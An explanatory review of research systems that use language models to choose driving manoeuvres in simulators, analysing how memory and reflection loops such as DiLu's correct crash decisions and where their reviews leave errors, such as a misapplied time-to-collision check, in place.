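# Language models as high-level driving decision makers: how far memory and reflection correct their mistakes

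## What a language model decides when it drives

Software for automated driving usually works in stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. A decision module then chooses a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lane, and motion control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this "Perception-Decision-Action" pipeline as the field's long-standing design. Since 2023, a number of research groups have used a large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text, as the decision module. The model chooses the manoeuvre, and other software controls the steering and pedals.

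Some of these groups also built systems that store past decisions as text. After a crash, a model reviews the record, looks for what went wrong and writes down a better decision for next time. This approach is attractive because it requires no retraining. It should be judged by whether the system then makes fewer mistakes of that kind, and whether the improvement holds under different conditions, such as heavier traffic or an extra lane.

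Researchers turned to language models mainly to handle rare situations. Li, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* that collecting more driving data helps less and less with these, because each new batch covers fewer situations that the old ones missed. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Like a Human*, give the example of a pickup truck that carries traffic cones across a junction. A human driver recognizes the cones as cargo, but a conventional system may mistake them for roadworks and brake. Developers can write a rule for cones on trucks, but the rule may then misfire when cones on the ground really do close a lane. Fu and colleagues had one model describe two photographs and passed the descriptions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. GPT-3.5 judged it unnecessary to slow down behind a truck with cones in its bed, but advised slowing down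 when cones also lay scattered on the road. These two cases illustrate what researchers hope language models can do, but they are too few to measure how well the models do it.

The other motive for using a language model is to get reasons that engineers can read. Hu and colleagues describe networks that go directly from camera images to driving commands as largely "black boxes". A language model can write out a reason for braking, and so can the newer vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output a driving plan. The written reason may or may not reflect what produced the choice.

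### Five manoeuvres and the software beneath them

Several of these systems take their manoeuvres from highway-env, a simplified motorway simulator. *Actions*, a page of the simulator's manual, lists five: accelerate, keep speed, decelerate, change lane left and change lane right. Each is a meta-action that only sets a target speed or lane, and built-in controllers then steer and accelerate towards it. If the model chooses a lane that doesn't exist, the simulator treats the choice as "keep speed". An impossible choice therefore never sends the car off the road, and it appears in a crash count only if a collision follows.

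The set of actions the model can choose from varies between systems. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LUNA-AD*, combine four speed actions (accelerate, decelerate, cruise, stop) with three lane actions, giving twelve choices. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, offer seven, including an emergency stop, and let other software choose how hard to brake or how quickly to change lane. They do this because they think a language model can produce a sensible-sounding command without knowing precisely what the vehicle can physically do.

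This division of labour makes mistakes harder to attribute, since a crash isn't always the decision module's fault. *DriveMA* (2026), a paper on vision-language-action models, notes that a correct high-level decision may still end in a driving path that does not carry it out.

### From a traffic scene to a prompt

A text-only model needs the scene in words. Here is an invented description of the kind these systems use:

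> You are driving on a road with four lanes, in the second lane from the right. Your speed is 24 m/s and your acceleration is 0. Car 12 is in your lane, 30 m ahead, at 19 m/s. Car 7 is in the lane to your left, 45 m ahead, at 26 m/s. Car 31 is in the lane to your right, 6 m ahead, at 21 m/s. No car is accelerating.

*DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an early system with both memory and reflection, generates a text description of the scene from the simulator's records. The description gives positions, speeds and accelerations, but not what other drivers intend or which of them are dangerous. Because the numbers come directly from the simulator, they contain no perception errors. Yao and colleagues also describe the lanes that lead to the right exit, pedestrians and cyclists, fixed objects, the traffic light and the route.

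The prompt, the whole text that the model receives, puts other material around the description. For the invented scene, a prompt modeled on DiLu's would contain the following.

| Part of the prompt | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | Act as an experienced driver. Reason step by step, then give the number of exactly one action. |
| Scene text | The description above |
| Allowed actions | Accelerate, keep speed, decelerate, change lane left, change lane right |
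| Driving intention | Drive safely and avoid collisions. |
| Retrieved examples | Three earlier scenes that resemble this one, each with the reasoning and decision judged right for it |

A person can change the driving intention, for instance to make the car head for an exit. The instructions stay the same from one decision to the next, while the software updates the scene, the allowed actions and the examples.

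The usual measure of urgency in driving is time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. Car 12 is 30 m ahead and 5 m/s slower, so the time to collision is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 seconds. For car 31, it would be 6 ÷ 3 = 2 seconds if the driver moved into its lane. Car 7 is pulling away, so there would be no collision at present speeds. Changing lane left looks like the best choice, provided no vehicle is coming up fast from behind in that lane. Neither the scene text nor these calculations cover that. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness of time to collision, which is that it treats vehicles in pairs and can miss danger that comes from the arrangement of several vehicles.

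Prompts differ in how much of this arithmetic they leave to the model. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the calculated value for each of three lanes, along with the car's own speed. In its prompt, a value below 2 seconds counts as dangerous, and the car should speed up only if the value for its own lane is above 3 seconds. The model must answer with only a number from 0 to 4. DiLu's prompt provides positions and speeds and leaves the model to calculate the rest, so an arithmetic error may lead to a wrong decision.

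DiLu also prompts the model to write out its reasoning step by step, known as chain-of-thought, before it gives its decision. In the invented scene, the model might write that accelerating would close the gap to car 12 faster, that at its current speed it would reach car 12 in six seconds, that car 31 blocks the right lane, and that the left lane is open, and then decide to change lane left. A small program reads the action number at the end and passes it to the simulator. Wen and colleagues wanted the intermediate steps because they expected a model that answers at once to invent things more readily in complicated traffic, and because written steps give a later analysis something specific to correct.

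The retrieved examples come from the memory, which stores past scenes, each with the reasoning and decision judged right for it. They serve as few-shot examples, which are worked cases in the prompt for the model to follow. A zero-shot prompt has none. The examples in a prompt may have different decisions. Wen and colleagues print a prompt with two examples in which the decision is to keep speed and one in which it is to decelerate.

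To find the right scenes in that store, the software uses a second kind of model, which converts text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. In a step called retrieval, the software embeds the current scene text, compares the result with the embeddings in memory and copies the closest cases into the prompt. Retrieval matches scenes by wording and meaning, which is not quite the similarity that matters to a driver. If the description puts car 31 "60 m ahead" instead of "6 m ahead", the text barely changes, but a lane change to the right becomes far safer. Chen and colleagues criticize plain-text memories for this reason, arguing that semantic matching cannot reliably distinguish scenes with small but safety-critical differences.

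### Where researchers test such systems

In an open-loop test, software compares the system's decisions with a recording, and those decisions don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test they do, so braking late leaves the system closer to the car in front and makes the next decision harder. Closed-loop testing can reveal errors that build on one another. Open-loop testing is cheaper and can use real sensor data, but a system may closely match a recorded human driver without driving well. *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that on nuScenes, a popular collection of driving recordings, a simple network given only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, achieved top scores for matching the human driver's path.

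Three test environments recur in this research.

| | highway-env | nuPlan | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Straight motorway, by default four lanes and 50 vehicles | City driving rebuilt from real recordings | Real camera and laser recordings |
| Other traffic | Cars react by a simple car-following rule | Replays the recording or, in a second mode, cars react by a simple rule | Replays the recording |
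| One test | By default 40 seconds, one decision per second | Usually 15 seconds, with a new plan ten times a second | One plan for 4 seconds |

Highway-env's default settings reward high speed and driving on the right, and penalise collisions. With the defaults in its *Getting Started* guide, speed adds up to 0.4 points, a collision subtracts 1 and a lane change adds nothing. Language-model studies tend not to use this reward and instead report a success rate, the share of test drives that end without the failures a study counts. Wen and colleagues count a drive as a success if the model makes 30 decisions in a row, one per second, without a collision. Anvar and colleagues also count collision-free drives, but they add a speed score that runs from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s. The speed score is useful because a slow car meets fewer others, so it can have a high success rate without being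 driven skilfully.

nuPlan is harder to satisfy by dawdling. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its closed-loop score runs from 0 to 1. Leaving the drivable area or failing to make progress sets the score for that scene to zero, and a collision for which the vehicle is to blame sets it to zero or halves it. Driving against traffic can do the same. What remains is a weighted average, with weights of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress along the route, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. nuPlan expects a path and not a meta-action, so Yao and colleagues put a motion planner between the language model's decision and the simulator.

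nuPlan's reactive mode covers only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, because Karnchanachari and colleagues found their behaviour too hard to model. The simulated drivers are crude too, and this affects the results. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with drivers that had learned from data, planners built on fixed rules lost some of their advantage and learned planners did better. A good score in reactive traffic is partly a score against one particular idea of how other people drive.

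NAVSIM sits between open and closed loop. The system looks at a real scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. Software then simulates the vehicle along that path while the other traffic repeats its recorded motion and does not react to the vehicle. The score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12.

Suppose a path stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps a safe margin, is comfortable and covers 80 per cent of the distance that a reference planner could safely have covered. It scores (4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or about 0.92. A path that hits a moving car scores 0, unless the collision counts as someone else's fault. On the standard test scenes, with scores multiplied by 100, human drivers score 94.8 and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 20.6. Before easy scenes were removed from the benchmark, that car scored 79 and humans scored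 91, so an average over ordinary driving can hide large differences in driving ability.

Version 2 of the NAVSIM benchmark adds four measures, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) lists as driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and an extended comfort check. It also adds a second stage that partly tests the consequences of a system's driving. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), this stage puts the system in synthetic follow-up scenes and gives the most weight to those nearest to where its first path ended. The original score can show that a revised plan is better than the first draft, but not how a system handles the results of its own driving. *NAVSIM* also warns that a high score does not always mean a high closed-loop score.

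### Four steps inside the word "reflection"

Suppose the model in the invented scene fails to account for how close car 31 is, changes lanes to the right and hits it. Papers in this field would call what the model does next reflection, but that word can refer to four different things: detecting the failure, finding the decision that caused it, replacing that decision with a correct one, and applying the lesson later.

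Collisions are easy to notice because a simulator reports every one. In *LUNA-AD*, a separate monitor detects such failures and only then triggers the reflecting model. *RESPOND* likewise separates detecting the event from analysing its cause and updating the memory. A near miss or a pointless stop is harder to notice because the drive continues and may well end in success.

Finding the cause is harder. The lane change is the likely cause of this crash, but in another crash the car may have sped up several seconds earlier, leaving no good option at the final decision. The controllers may also have carried out a correct decision badly, in which case changing the decision would not fix the problem.

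Next the model has to propose a better decision, such as "decelerate". That decision is untested, however persuasive the model's explanation for it. Only a rerun from the same moment would show whether braking avoids the crash or causes a rear-end collision instead.

The system then has to retrieve the lesson when it applies, such as when a car is 8 m ahead in the next lane of a five-lane road. The lesson should not prevent a safe lane change when the gap is 60 m. This depends on the retrieval step and on whether the model follows the example once it is in the prompt. A system can analyse every crash correctly and still crash just as often if it never retrieves the stored correction for the decisions where it applies. Crashes may also become rarer because the extra examples make the car more cautious everywhere, without correcting any particular mistake.

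## How a crash becomes a stored lesson

DiLu joined these steps into a working loop in 2023, and several later systems extend it. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) credit DiLu with establishing the pattern in which a model reasons about a scene, reflects on the drive afterwards and memorizes the result. But when they rebuilt DiLu and tested it with separate memories built from ten sets of practice drives, it beat a version without memory in only one of the ten cases.

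DiLu consists of a simulator, a database and two unmodified OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 drives, and GPT-4 reviews the crashes. Wen and colleagues chose GPT-4 for the reviews because it was much better than GPT-3.5 at repairing faulty output and checking facts.

### One decision, once a second

Every simulated second, a small program called the scene descriptor writes the scene text by filling in standard sentences. The text goes into the prompt, and an OpenAI model also turns it into an embedding, which the software uses to search the memory.

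The software then copies the closest cases into the prompt (one, three or five in the experiments). The search compares only the scene text, not the driving intention, so a car heading for an exit may well receive examples from drives where the only goal was to avoid collisions.

GPT-3.5 could not complete a single drive without examples, so the memory cannot start empty. Wen and colleagues picked a few scenes and wrote out the correct reasoning and decision for each by hand. In the main experiments, the memory starts with five of these cases, and the rest come from the system's own drives.

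Those five hand-written cases probably have more influence than their number suggests, because GPT-3.5 can copy an example's method along with its conclusion. In the printed decisions, it follows a fixed routine of checking whether it can accelerate, then whether it can keep its speed, then whether it must brake. It considers lane changes "with caution and not too frequently", and it compares the gap ahead with a "preferred" following distance of 30 m. That figure appears in neither the fixed instructions nor the scene text, so it most likely came from the hand-written cases and passed from one memory to the next.

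A decoder reads the action number from GPT-3.5's reply, and the cycle repeats one simulated second later. Each decision took DiLu five to ten seconds of real time, so this pace is possible only in a simulator that waits for the answers. The software saves the prompt and reply from every step, and DiLu works from this record after the drive.

### Sorting drives and rewriting decisions

DiLu classes a finished drive as safe if it ended without a collision or other hazardous incident, and as unsafe otherwise. It samples several key decisions from each safe drive and adds them to the memory unchanged. The only evidence that these decisions were good is that the drive ended safely, so a lane change that led to an unnoticed near miss can enter the memory as an example of good driving.

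After an unsafe drive, GPT-4 reviews the faulty decision. Its prompt includes the scene description, GPT-3.5's full reply, a statement that the action caused a collision and the reasoning must therefore contain a mistake, and an instruction to check every step carefully. GPT-4 must return an analysis of the mistake, advice on avoiding similar ones, and a corrected version of the whole reply. The corrected reply keeps the usual format, ending with an action number, so the software can store it like any other case.

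Wen and colleagues describe storing the corrected reasoning and the revised decision, but do not mention storing the analysis or the advice. If the system does not store these, a general rule such as "leave enough space before changing lanes" can affect later drives only to the extent that GPT-3.5 infers it from the worked case.

The prompt also specifies in advance which decision was at fault. Wen and colleagues consider that decision easy to identify, because GPT-3.5 has written out its reasoning and a reader can search it for the cause. That is fair when the last decision before the crash was the mistake. But if the mistake came earlier and DiLu submits the last decision, GPT-4 has to propose a better action even if none was available by then.

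DiLu does not return to the scene to try the new decision, a gap that *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) identifies. It stores the correction based only on GPT-4's judgment. The prompt later presents all retrieved cases as successful past decisions and instructs GPT-3.5 to refer to them. It does not indicate which cases a person wrote, which came from a safe drive and which GPT-4 proposed after a crash.

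### The idea came from tasks with a second attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used written lessons from failure slightly before DiLu did. A model attempted a task, an evaluator scored the attempt, and another model used the score and the record of the attempt to write a short text about what went wrong. The prompt for the next attempt included that text. The memory usually held only one to three such texts. On 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding a spatula in a drawer, the system completed 130 within 12 rounds of attempts, while the same model without reflection stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

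In Reflexion the model retries the same task, so if a lesson is useless, the attempt fails again and the model writes a new one. DiLu doesn't retry the scene but stores the lesson in a database and retrieves it in a different scene, where a good or bad outcome reveals little about whether the lesson was right. Shinn and colleagues themselves list Reflexion's reliance on a model's ability to evaluate its own work as a weakness, and they offer no formal guarantee of success.

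DiLu does not cite Reflexion. The two are linked by *Drive Like a Human*, which members of the DiLu team published two months earlier and which cites Reflexion. In that paper, Fu and colleagues took the corrections from an expert. In their example, two cars meet in a lane slightly wider than the two cars combined. GPT-3.5 advised stopping to let the other car pass. The expert replied that a human driver would keep moving and edge to the left. GPT-3.5 then summarized the situation and stored it with the expert's decision. When given a variant with different speeds and positions, it advised driving on.

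DiLu uses GPT-4 instead of a human expert to correct mistakes. Wen and colleagues accept that a person could do this, but they wanted the system to learn from its mistakes on its own. This saves an expert's time, but it also removes the one participant who could be expected to know the right answer. The only outside information left is the simulator's report of a collision, which doesn't indicate what the system should have done instead.

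### The crash with vehicle 408

Wen and colleagues print one correction in full, three ordinary decisions and a sample prompt to illustrate their system. Errors in these examples show what mistakes the system can let through, but individual cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

In the printed crash, DiLu's car was travelling at 19.34 m/s in the second lane from the right. GPT-3.5 decided against accelerating or keeping the same speed, because either would bring the car closer to vehicle 128 in the same lane. It described the distance to vehicle 408, in the lane to the right, as "appropriate". It then chose to change lanes to the right, and the car hit vehicle 408.

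| | Vehicle 128 | Vehicle 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Same lane | Lane to the right |
| Position | 531.70 m, so 50.79 m ahead | 481.25 m, so 0.34 m ahead |
| Speed | 18.19 m/s, so closing at 1.15 m/s | 17.82 m/s, so closing at 1.52 m/s |
| GPT-3.5's judgement | Keeping speed may cause a collision | Changing lane is feasible |
| GPT-4's judgement | Keeping speed may cause a collision | Changing lane is not feasible |

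GPT-4 found the fatal error. It pointed out that vehicle 408 was only slightly ahead, so a lane change carried a high risk of collision. In the corrected reasoning, it did the subtraction that GPT-3.5 had skipped, 481.25 − 480.91 = 0.34 m, and calculated a time to collision of 0.34 ÷ 1.52 = 0.22 seconds. It judged this too short for a lane change and decided to brake. Staying in the lane would have avoided vehicle 408, so the review corrected the most important mistake.

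Time to collision is the wrong calculation here, though. It applies when one vehicle is following another, with the gap measured from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. According to highway-env's *Kinematics*, a page of the simulator's manual, vehicles are 5.0 m long and 2.0 m wide. The positions refer to the same point on each vehicle, so two cars whose positions differ by 0.34 m are side by side, overlapping along 4.66 m of their length. There is no following gap, and the collision comes from the sideways movement and has almost nothing to do with the closing speed of 1.52 m/s.

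GPT-4 got the right answer because the distance, 0.34 m, was small relative to the closing speed, 1.52 m/s. If every position stayed the same but vehicle 408 travelled at 19.29 m/s instead of 17.82, the closing speed would be 0.05 m/s, and the same formula would give 0.34 ÷ 0.05 = 6.8 seconds. That is far above the 2-second danger threshold in the prompt by Anvar and colleagues, so the lane change would pass the check even though it would hit the side of vehicle 408.

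The formula would fail more completely if vehicle 408 were slightly faster. At 20.00 m/s it would be pulling away from DiLu's car, so the formula would give an infinite time to collision. But it would still have to gain 4.66 m before its rear bumper cleared the front of DiLu's car, which would take about seven seconds at an advantage of 0.66 m/s. A lane change in the next few seconds would end in the same crash. GPT-3.5 could plausibly make this mistake when reasoning from the stored case. In another of the printed decisions, it approved a move to the right partly because the car there was faster, which did no harm because that car was 12.87 m ahead.

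A sound test would begin with the overlap. If the two positions differ by less than a car's length plus a margin, the lane is occupied, whatever the speeds. Only when the lane is clear does it make sense to calculate a time to collision with the vehicle ahead, and another for any vehicle coming up from behind. Guo and colleagues put the checks in this order in a rule for approaching a vehicle ahead:

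- If the gap is zero or less, the risk is 1, the maximum.
- If there is a gap and it is not shrinking, the risk is 0.
- Otherwise the risk is (6 − time to collision) ÷ 3, limited to the range from 0 to 1, so it is 1 at 3 seconds or less and 0 at 6 seconds or more.

They use the rule only when a car is closing quickly on a very slow one, and rate other encounters by a different method. But GPT-4's calculation lacked the rule's first line. The bumper-to-bumper gap to vehicle 408 is 0.34 − 5.0 = −4.66 m, which is enough to decide the matter without considering speed.

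### The error that the review left in place

Vehicle 128 was 50.79 m ahead, and DiLu's car was gaining on it by 1.15 m/s. At that rate, catching up would take about 44 seconds, or about 40 after subtracting a car's length to get the gap between bumpers. The whole test drive lasts 30 seconds. GPT-3.5 nevertheless wrote that keeping the same speed "may result in a collision" and ruled out that option. GPT-4, instructed to check every step, repeated the passage word for word in the corrected version.

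The misjudgement about vehicle 128 did not directly cause the crash, since the car did not hit that vehicle, but it led GPT-3.5 to consider changing lanes. GPT-3.5 had already rejected accelerating and keeping speed, and it proposed moving right "to avoid a potential collision" with a car some 40 seconds away. If it had judged that distance correctly, it would have had no reason to leave its lane. GPT-4 corrected the second mistake but kept the misjudgement that had led to it.

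The two judgements in GPT-3.5's reply are inconsistent. GPT-3.5 treated vehicle 128, which is slower than DiLu's car and 50.79 m away, as a threat. But it gave lower speed as a reason to move into vehicle 408's lane, even though vehicle 408 is slower still and only 0.34 m away.

Keeping speed was probably the best choice available. If nobody changed speed, after ten seconds vehicle 128 would still be 39 m ahead, and DiLu's car would have passed vehicle 408 and be almost 10 m clear of it. Braking was unnecessary, and its safety depended on what was behind the car, which does not appear in either model's reasoning.

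Braking once without need matters little, but it matters more as an example for later drives, because it shows braking as the right response to a 50 m gap closing at about 1 m/s. In another printed decision, GPT-3.5 was 53.34 m behind a car and closing at 3.93 m/s, with a time to collision of under 14 seconds, and it judged that it could keep its speed. A memory could hold both cases, and the one that reached the prompt would be whichever scene description happened to resemble the new one more closely.

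An error of this kind can also multiply. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of memory designs, names "self-reinforcing error" as the central risk of memories built from reflection. In DiLu, GPT-3.5 could retrieve the case and brake needlessly behind a distant car. Braking there seldom causes a crash, so the drive would probably end safely. DiLu samples decisions from safe drives to store, and it might store the needless braking along with the reasoning behind it. The memory would then contain two cases that support needless braking, and the next search would be more likely to find one. Wen and colleagues describe no step that removes or rechecks old memories. They do not report whether this sequence ever occurred, and a count of collisions would not reveal it.

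### Wrong reasons for harmless decisions

Wen and colleagues write on DiLu's project page that the system "consistently makes safe and logical decisions". The printed cases support the claim of safety better than the claim of logic. In one case, the car ahead is 29.55 m away, and GPT-3.5 wrote that this was more than its preferred following distance of 30 m. It also calculated that the other car was 0.27 m/s faster, then gave the difference as 1.27 m/s in the next sentence. Neither error changed the decision to change lanes to the right, which looks reasonable on the figures given. In their commentary, Wen and colleagues say GPT-3.5 concluded that the distance was slightly shorter than ideal but still safe. That would have been a sensible argument, but GPT-3.5 had written that the distance was longer than it preferred.

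A case in the sample prompt has a worse fault, and it had already been retrieved from memory as an example for GPT-3.5 to follow. DiLu's car is at 399.89 m, and car 952 is 22.26 m ahead and 9.95 m/s slower. At those speeds the gap would close in a little over two seconds, or less than two if measured between bumpers, which is a good reason to brake. The stored reasoning treats this distance as safe and instead justifies braking by car 776, which is supposedly 11.79 m behind. But car 776 is at 411.68 m, and positions increase in the direction of travel, so it is in front. If it had been behind, braking would have brought it closer.

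The decision in this example is right, but the reasoning behind it is wrong. DiLu has no good way to detect this, because it selects examples by how the drive ended, and braking avoids the crash whether or not the reason for it is sound. The faulty reasoning still goes into later prompts. If the road ahead were empty and another car were 12 m behind, following that reasoning would mean braking in front of that car.

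GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and Guo and colleagues already run their system on GPT-6-Astra. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes like the one with 29.55 and 30. It is less clear that a better model would fix the treatment of vehicle 128, since GPT-4 made no arithmetical mistake there and did no arithmetic beyond what it had copied. The prompt had directed its attention to the action that caused the collision, which did not include the distance to vehicle 128.

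## Later designs for memory, reflection and safety rules

DiLu reviews a decision only after a failed drive, asks one model for a verdict and stores the result as text. It has no rules that could block a bad choice. Later systems changed each of these features.

*Continuously Learning, Adapting, and Improving* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2024) presents LeapAD, which was developed partly by the DiLu team and drives from camera images in CARLA, a simulator of city streets. *LeapVAD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is its successor. In *AGENTSCODRIVER* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), several vehicles also exchange messages about their planned actions. *Hybrid-Driving* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model written rules but has no reflection. RESPOND and LUNA-AD are the most recent of these designs and differ most from DiLu.

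| System | What triggers a review | What the system stores | How it finds a stored case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | Unsafe drive | Scene text, reasoning, decision | Text embedding |
| AgentsCoDriver | Every decision | The same, plus a written lesson | Text embedding |
| LeapAD | Accident | Scene text, reasoning, decision | Embedding of a short caption |
| LeapVAD | Accident | Scene text, reasoning, decision | Numbers computed from the camera image and the car's own state |
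| Hybrid-Driving | No review | Counts of what followed each action | Most similar pattern of danger levels |
| RESPOND | Collision or safety violation | Risk grid with an action, and partial patterns | Exact match, then partial match |
| LUNA-AD | Collision or stall | Scene text, ranked decisions, reasons | Text embedding |

### What triggers a review

DiLu gives its reviewing model a single decision, so the model cannot identify a mistake made earlier. LeapAD keeps the last ten samples, taken once a second, each with its scene description, reasoning and decision. After an accident, GPT-4 receives all ten and has to identify the one containing the mistake. In the example from Ma, Wen and colleagues, it traced a collision to a decision two samples earlier. The car had been moving at 3.3 m/s with another vehicle 6.98 m ahead, and the driving model had chosen to keep its speed. GPT-4 concluded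 that the car should have stopped.

LeapAD makes two decisions a second, so about half of them never enter the longer record. GPT-4 also works only from text, so it can't detect a car that the vision model left out of the description. One of the failures shown in the paper is a collision with a car that the vision model missed at the left rear edge of the camera's view.

LUNA-AD reviews only the latest decision but watches for two kinds of failure. Its monitor draws a rectangle around each vehicle, person and object, and checks whether any of them overlapped the car's own rectangle since the last decision. It also looks for stalls. Yao and colleagues define a stall over the last H decision cycles:

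stall = (average speed < threshold) and (traffic light green or absent in every cycle).

With H set to 4 and a threshold of 0.5 m/s, speeds of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 m/s average 0.4 m/s and trigger a warning, but only if every reading of the light was green. The stall check matters because a car that barely moves will rarely hit anything, so a system that learns only from collisions gets no feedback that would correct the stalling.

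The formula can't distinguish a poor decision from a wait for pedestrians. LUNA-AD therefore passes each warning to a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, which either revises the decision or answers "normal" and leaves it unchanged. After a collision, DeepSeek-R1 can't answer "normal". The monitor doesn't check who was at fault, so if another car hits LUNA-AD's car from behind, DeepSeek-R1 has to revise a decision that may have been correct. nuPlan's own score doesn't penalize such collisions.

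AgentsCoDriver reviews every decision, whether or not it led to a failure. A second instance of the language model scores the decision and a third writes feedback. This could in principle catch a dangerous decision that happened to end well. However, the scoring model receives only the scene, the reasoning and the decision, not the outcome, so its score reflects only how sensible the decision sounds. Hu, Fang and colleagues built the system on GPT-3.5, so the scores depend on the same judgement the review is meant to correct.

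Most of these triggers do not detect near misses. LUNA-AD checks whether two rectangles overlap, so it records nothing when they pass 10 cm apart. Chen and colleagues mention near misses in one description of RESPOND's trigger but not in another. They give no distance or time threshold for a near miss.

Needless braking also goes undetected, because a car that slows from 24 to 18 m/s on an empty road has neither crashed nor stalled. LeapVAD drives more cautiously than LeapAD, and Ma, Wei and colleagues report that it sometimes exceeds the time limit for a route. Only accidents trigger its reflection, so it learns nothing from those drives. RESPOND's prompt includes an instruction to keep roughly to the average speed of surrounding traffic, which discourages slow driving but doesn't identify particular decisions as mistakes.

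Luck is even harder to account for. A reckless lane change may succeed because another driver brakes, and a sound decision may end in a crash that someone else caused. To separate luck from good judgement, a system would have to replay the scene several times with small changes in the other drivers' behaviour, which none of these triggers does.

### Who judges the decision

LeapAD divides the work between a slow model and a fast one. GPT-4 first drives in the simulator, guided by written traffic rules, and the system saves its reasoning and decisions. Ma, Wen and colleagues then trained Qwen1.5, a model with 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on these cases. The small model, which runs about five times faster than GPT-4, does the later driving, and the system uses GPT-4 again only after accidents. *Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, groups LeapAD and LeapVAD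 with Actor-Reasoner, which also combines quick retrieval with slower reasoning.

The arrangement makes driving cheaper, but both the original lessons and the corrections now come from GPT-4. The larger LeapAD memory holds about 18,000 cases from GPT-4's driving and only about 100 from reflection, so a correction has to resemble the current scene very closely to be among the three cases that reach the prompt. Ma, Wen and colleagues also removed some low-quality cases that came from drives with poor scores, which DiLu did not do.

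LUNA-AD aims to make the original lessons more reliable by asking the model for several judgements. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 the same scene ten times, sampling with enough randomness for the answers to differ. The model then rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1 in a separate query, without seeing the other nine. The probability of an action is the total confidence in the answers that gave that action, divided by the total confidence in all ten answers.

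Suppose six answers are "cruise, keep lane" with confidence 0.8 each, three are "decelerate, keep lane" with 0.9 each, and one is "accelerate, keep lane" with 0.3. The confidences add up to 4.8 + 2.7 + 0.3 = 7.8, so cruising gets 4.8 ÷ 7.8 = 0.62, decelerating 0.35 and accelerating 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 then writes one explanation that covers the recommended actions. Yao and colleagues produced about 10,200 cases this way. In this example, the case would include decelerating as another reasonable choice, whereas a memory like DiLu's would have kept only one answer.

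Taking ten samples protects against a single unlucky answer, but not against a mistake that the model makes every time. DeepSeek-V3 also rates its own answers, so it may well give a repeated mistake a high confidence rating. For example, all ten answers could treat a slightly slower car 50 m ahead as a threat, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did with vehicle 128.

Yao and colleagues then used the cases to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough for a single consumer graphics card. This is distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's answers. The small model learns two tasks at once, predicting the probability of each of the twelve actions and writing the explanation. The training error is

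error in the text + 0.7 × error in the probabilities,

where the second term measures how far the predicted probabilities depart from those of the ten judgements. When driving, the model normally produces only the probabilities, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Writing an explanation takes about 16.5 seconds, so it does this only when the monitor reports a failure.

This saves time, but the reviewer, DeepSeek-R1, now examines reasons written after the failure, whereas in DiLu the reasoning came before the decision and could have shaped it. LUNA-AD's small model writes these reasons starting from a list of the actions it had already ranked, so DeepSeek-R1 may find a flaw in the explanation that played no part in the decision.

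Yao and colleagues also withheld from DeepSeek-R1 the examples retrieved for the driving prompt, so that its review would focus on the traffic situation. If a misleading example caused the mistake, DeepSeek-R1 can't identify it, and the example stays in memory. The revised case is added to memory without probabilities and serves only as a retrieved example, so it doesn't change the small model.

If the car crashed while changing lanes, RESPOND records the side it was moving towards as unsafe for that pattern of surrounding traffic, without using the reviewing model. Applied to DiLu's crash with vehicle 408, this rule would have given the right lesson without GPT-4's mistaken use of time to collision, but it would not have corrected the misjudgement about vehicle 128. For other crashes, GPT-4o receives the situation before and after the collision, the action taken and the state of the object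 the car hit, then proposes a better action.

Hybrid-Driving estimates the risk of an action by counting what followed it in simulation. Wang and colleagues ran a driver that chose actions at random in highway-env for about 100,000 frames per traffic setting, and recorded which kind of scene followed each action. An action's risk is the average risk of those scenes, weighted by how often each occurred. If moving left from one kind of scene led 30 times to a scene with risk 0.5 and 10 times to one with risk 1.5, its risk is (30 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.5) ÷ 40 = 0.75. These estimates come from recorded outcomes rather than persuasive explanations, but they still depend on how well the risk score measures danger.

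### The form of the lesson

Hu, Fang and colleagues kept memory as text but divided it into three parts. The commonsense memory holds traffic rules and basic driving knowledge. The experience memory holds past scenes with their reasoning and actions, as DiLu's does. The reflection memory adds an explicit lesson to a corrected case, so the model doesn't have to infer general advice from a worked example. People wrote the first entries, including some mistaken decisions and the lessons to draw from them.

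RESPOND replaces most of the text with a grid of 15 danger levels, each from 0 to 3. The three columns are the car's own lane and the lanes on either side, and the five rows run from behind the car to in front of it.

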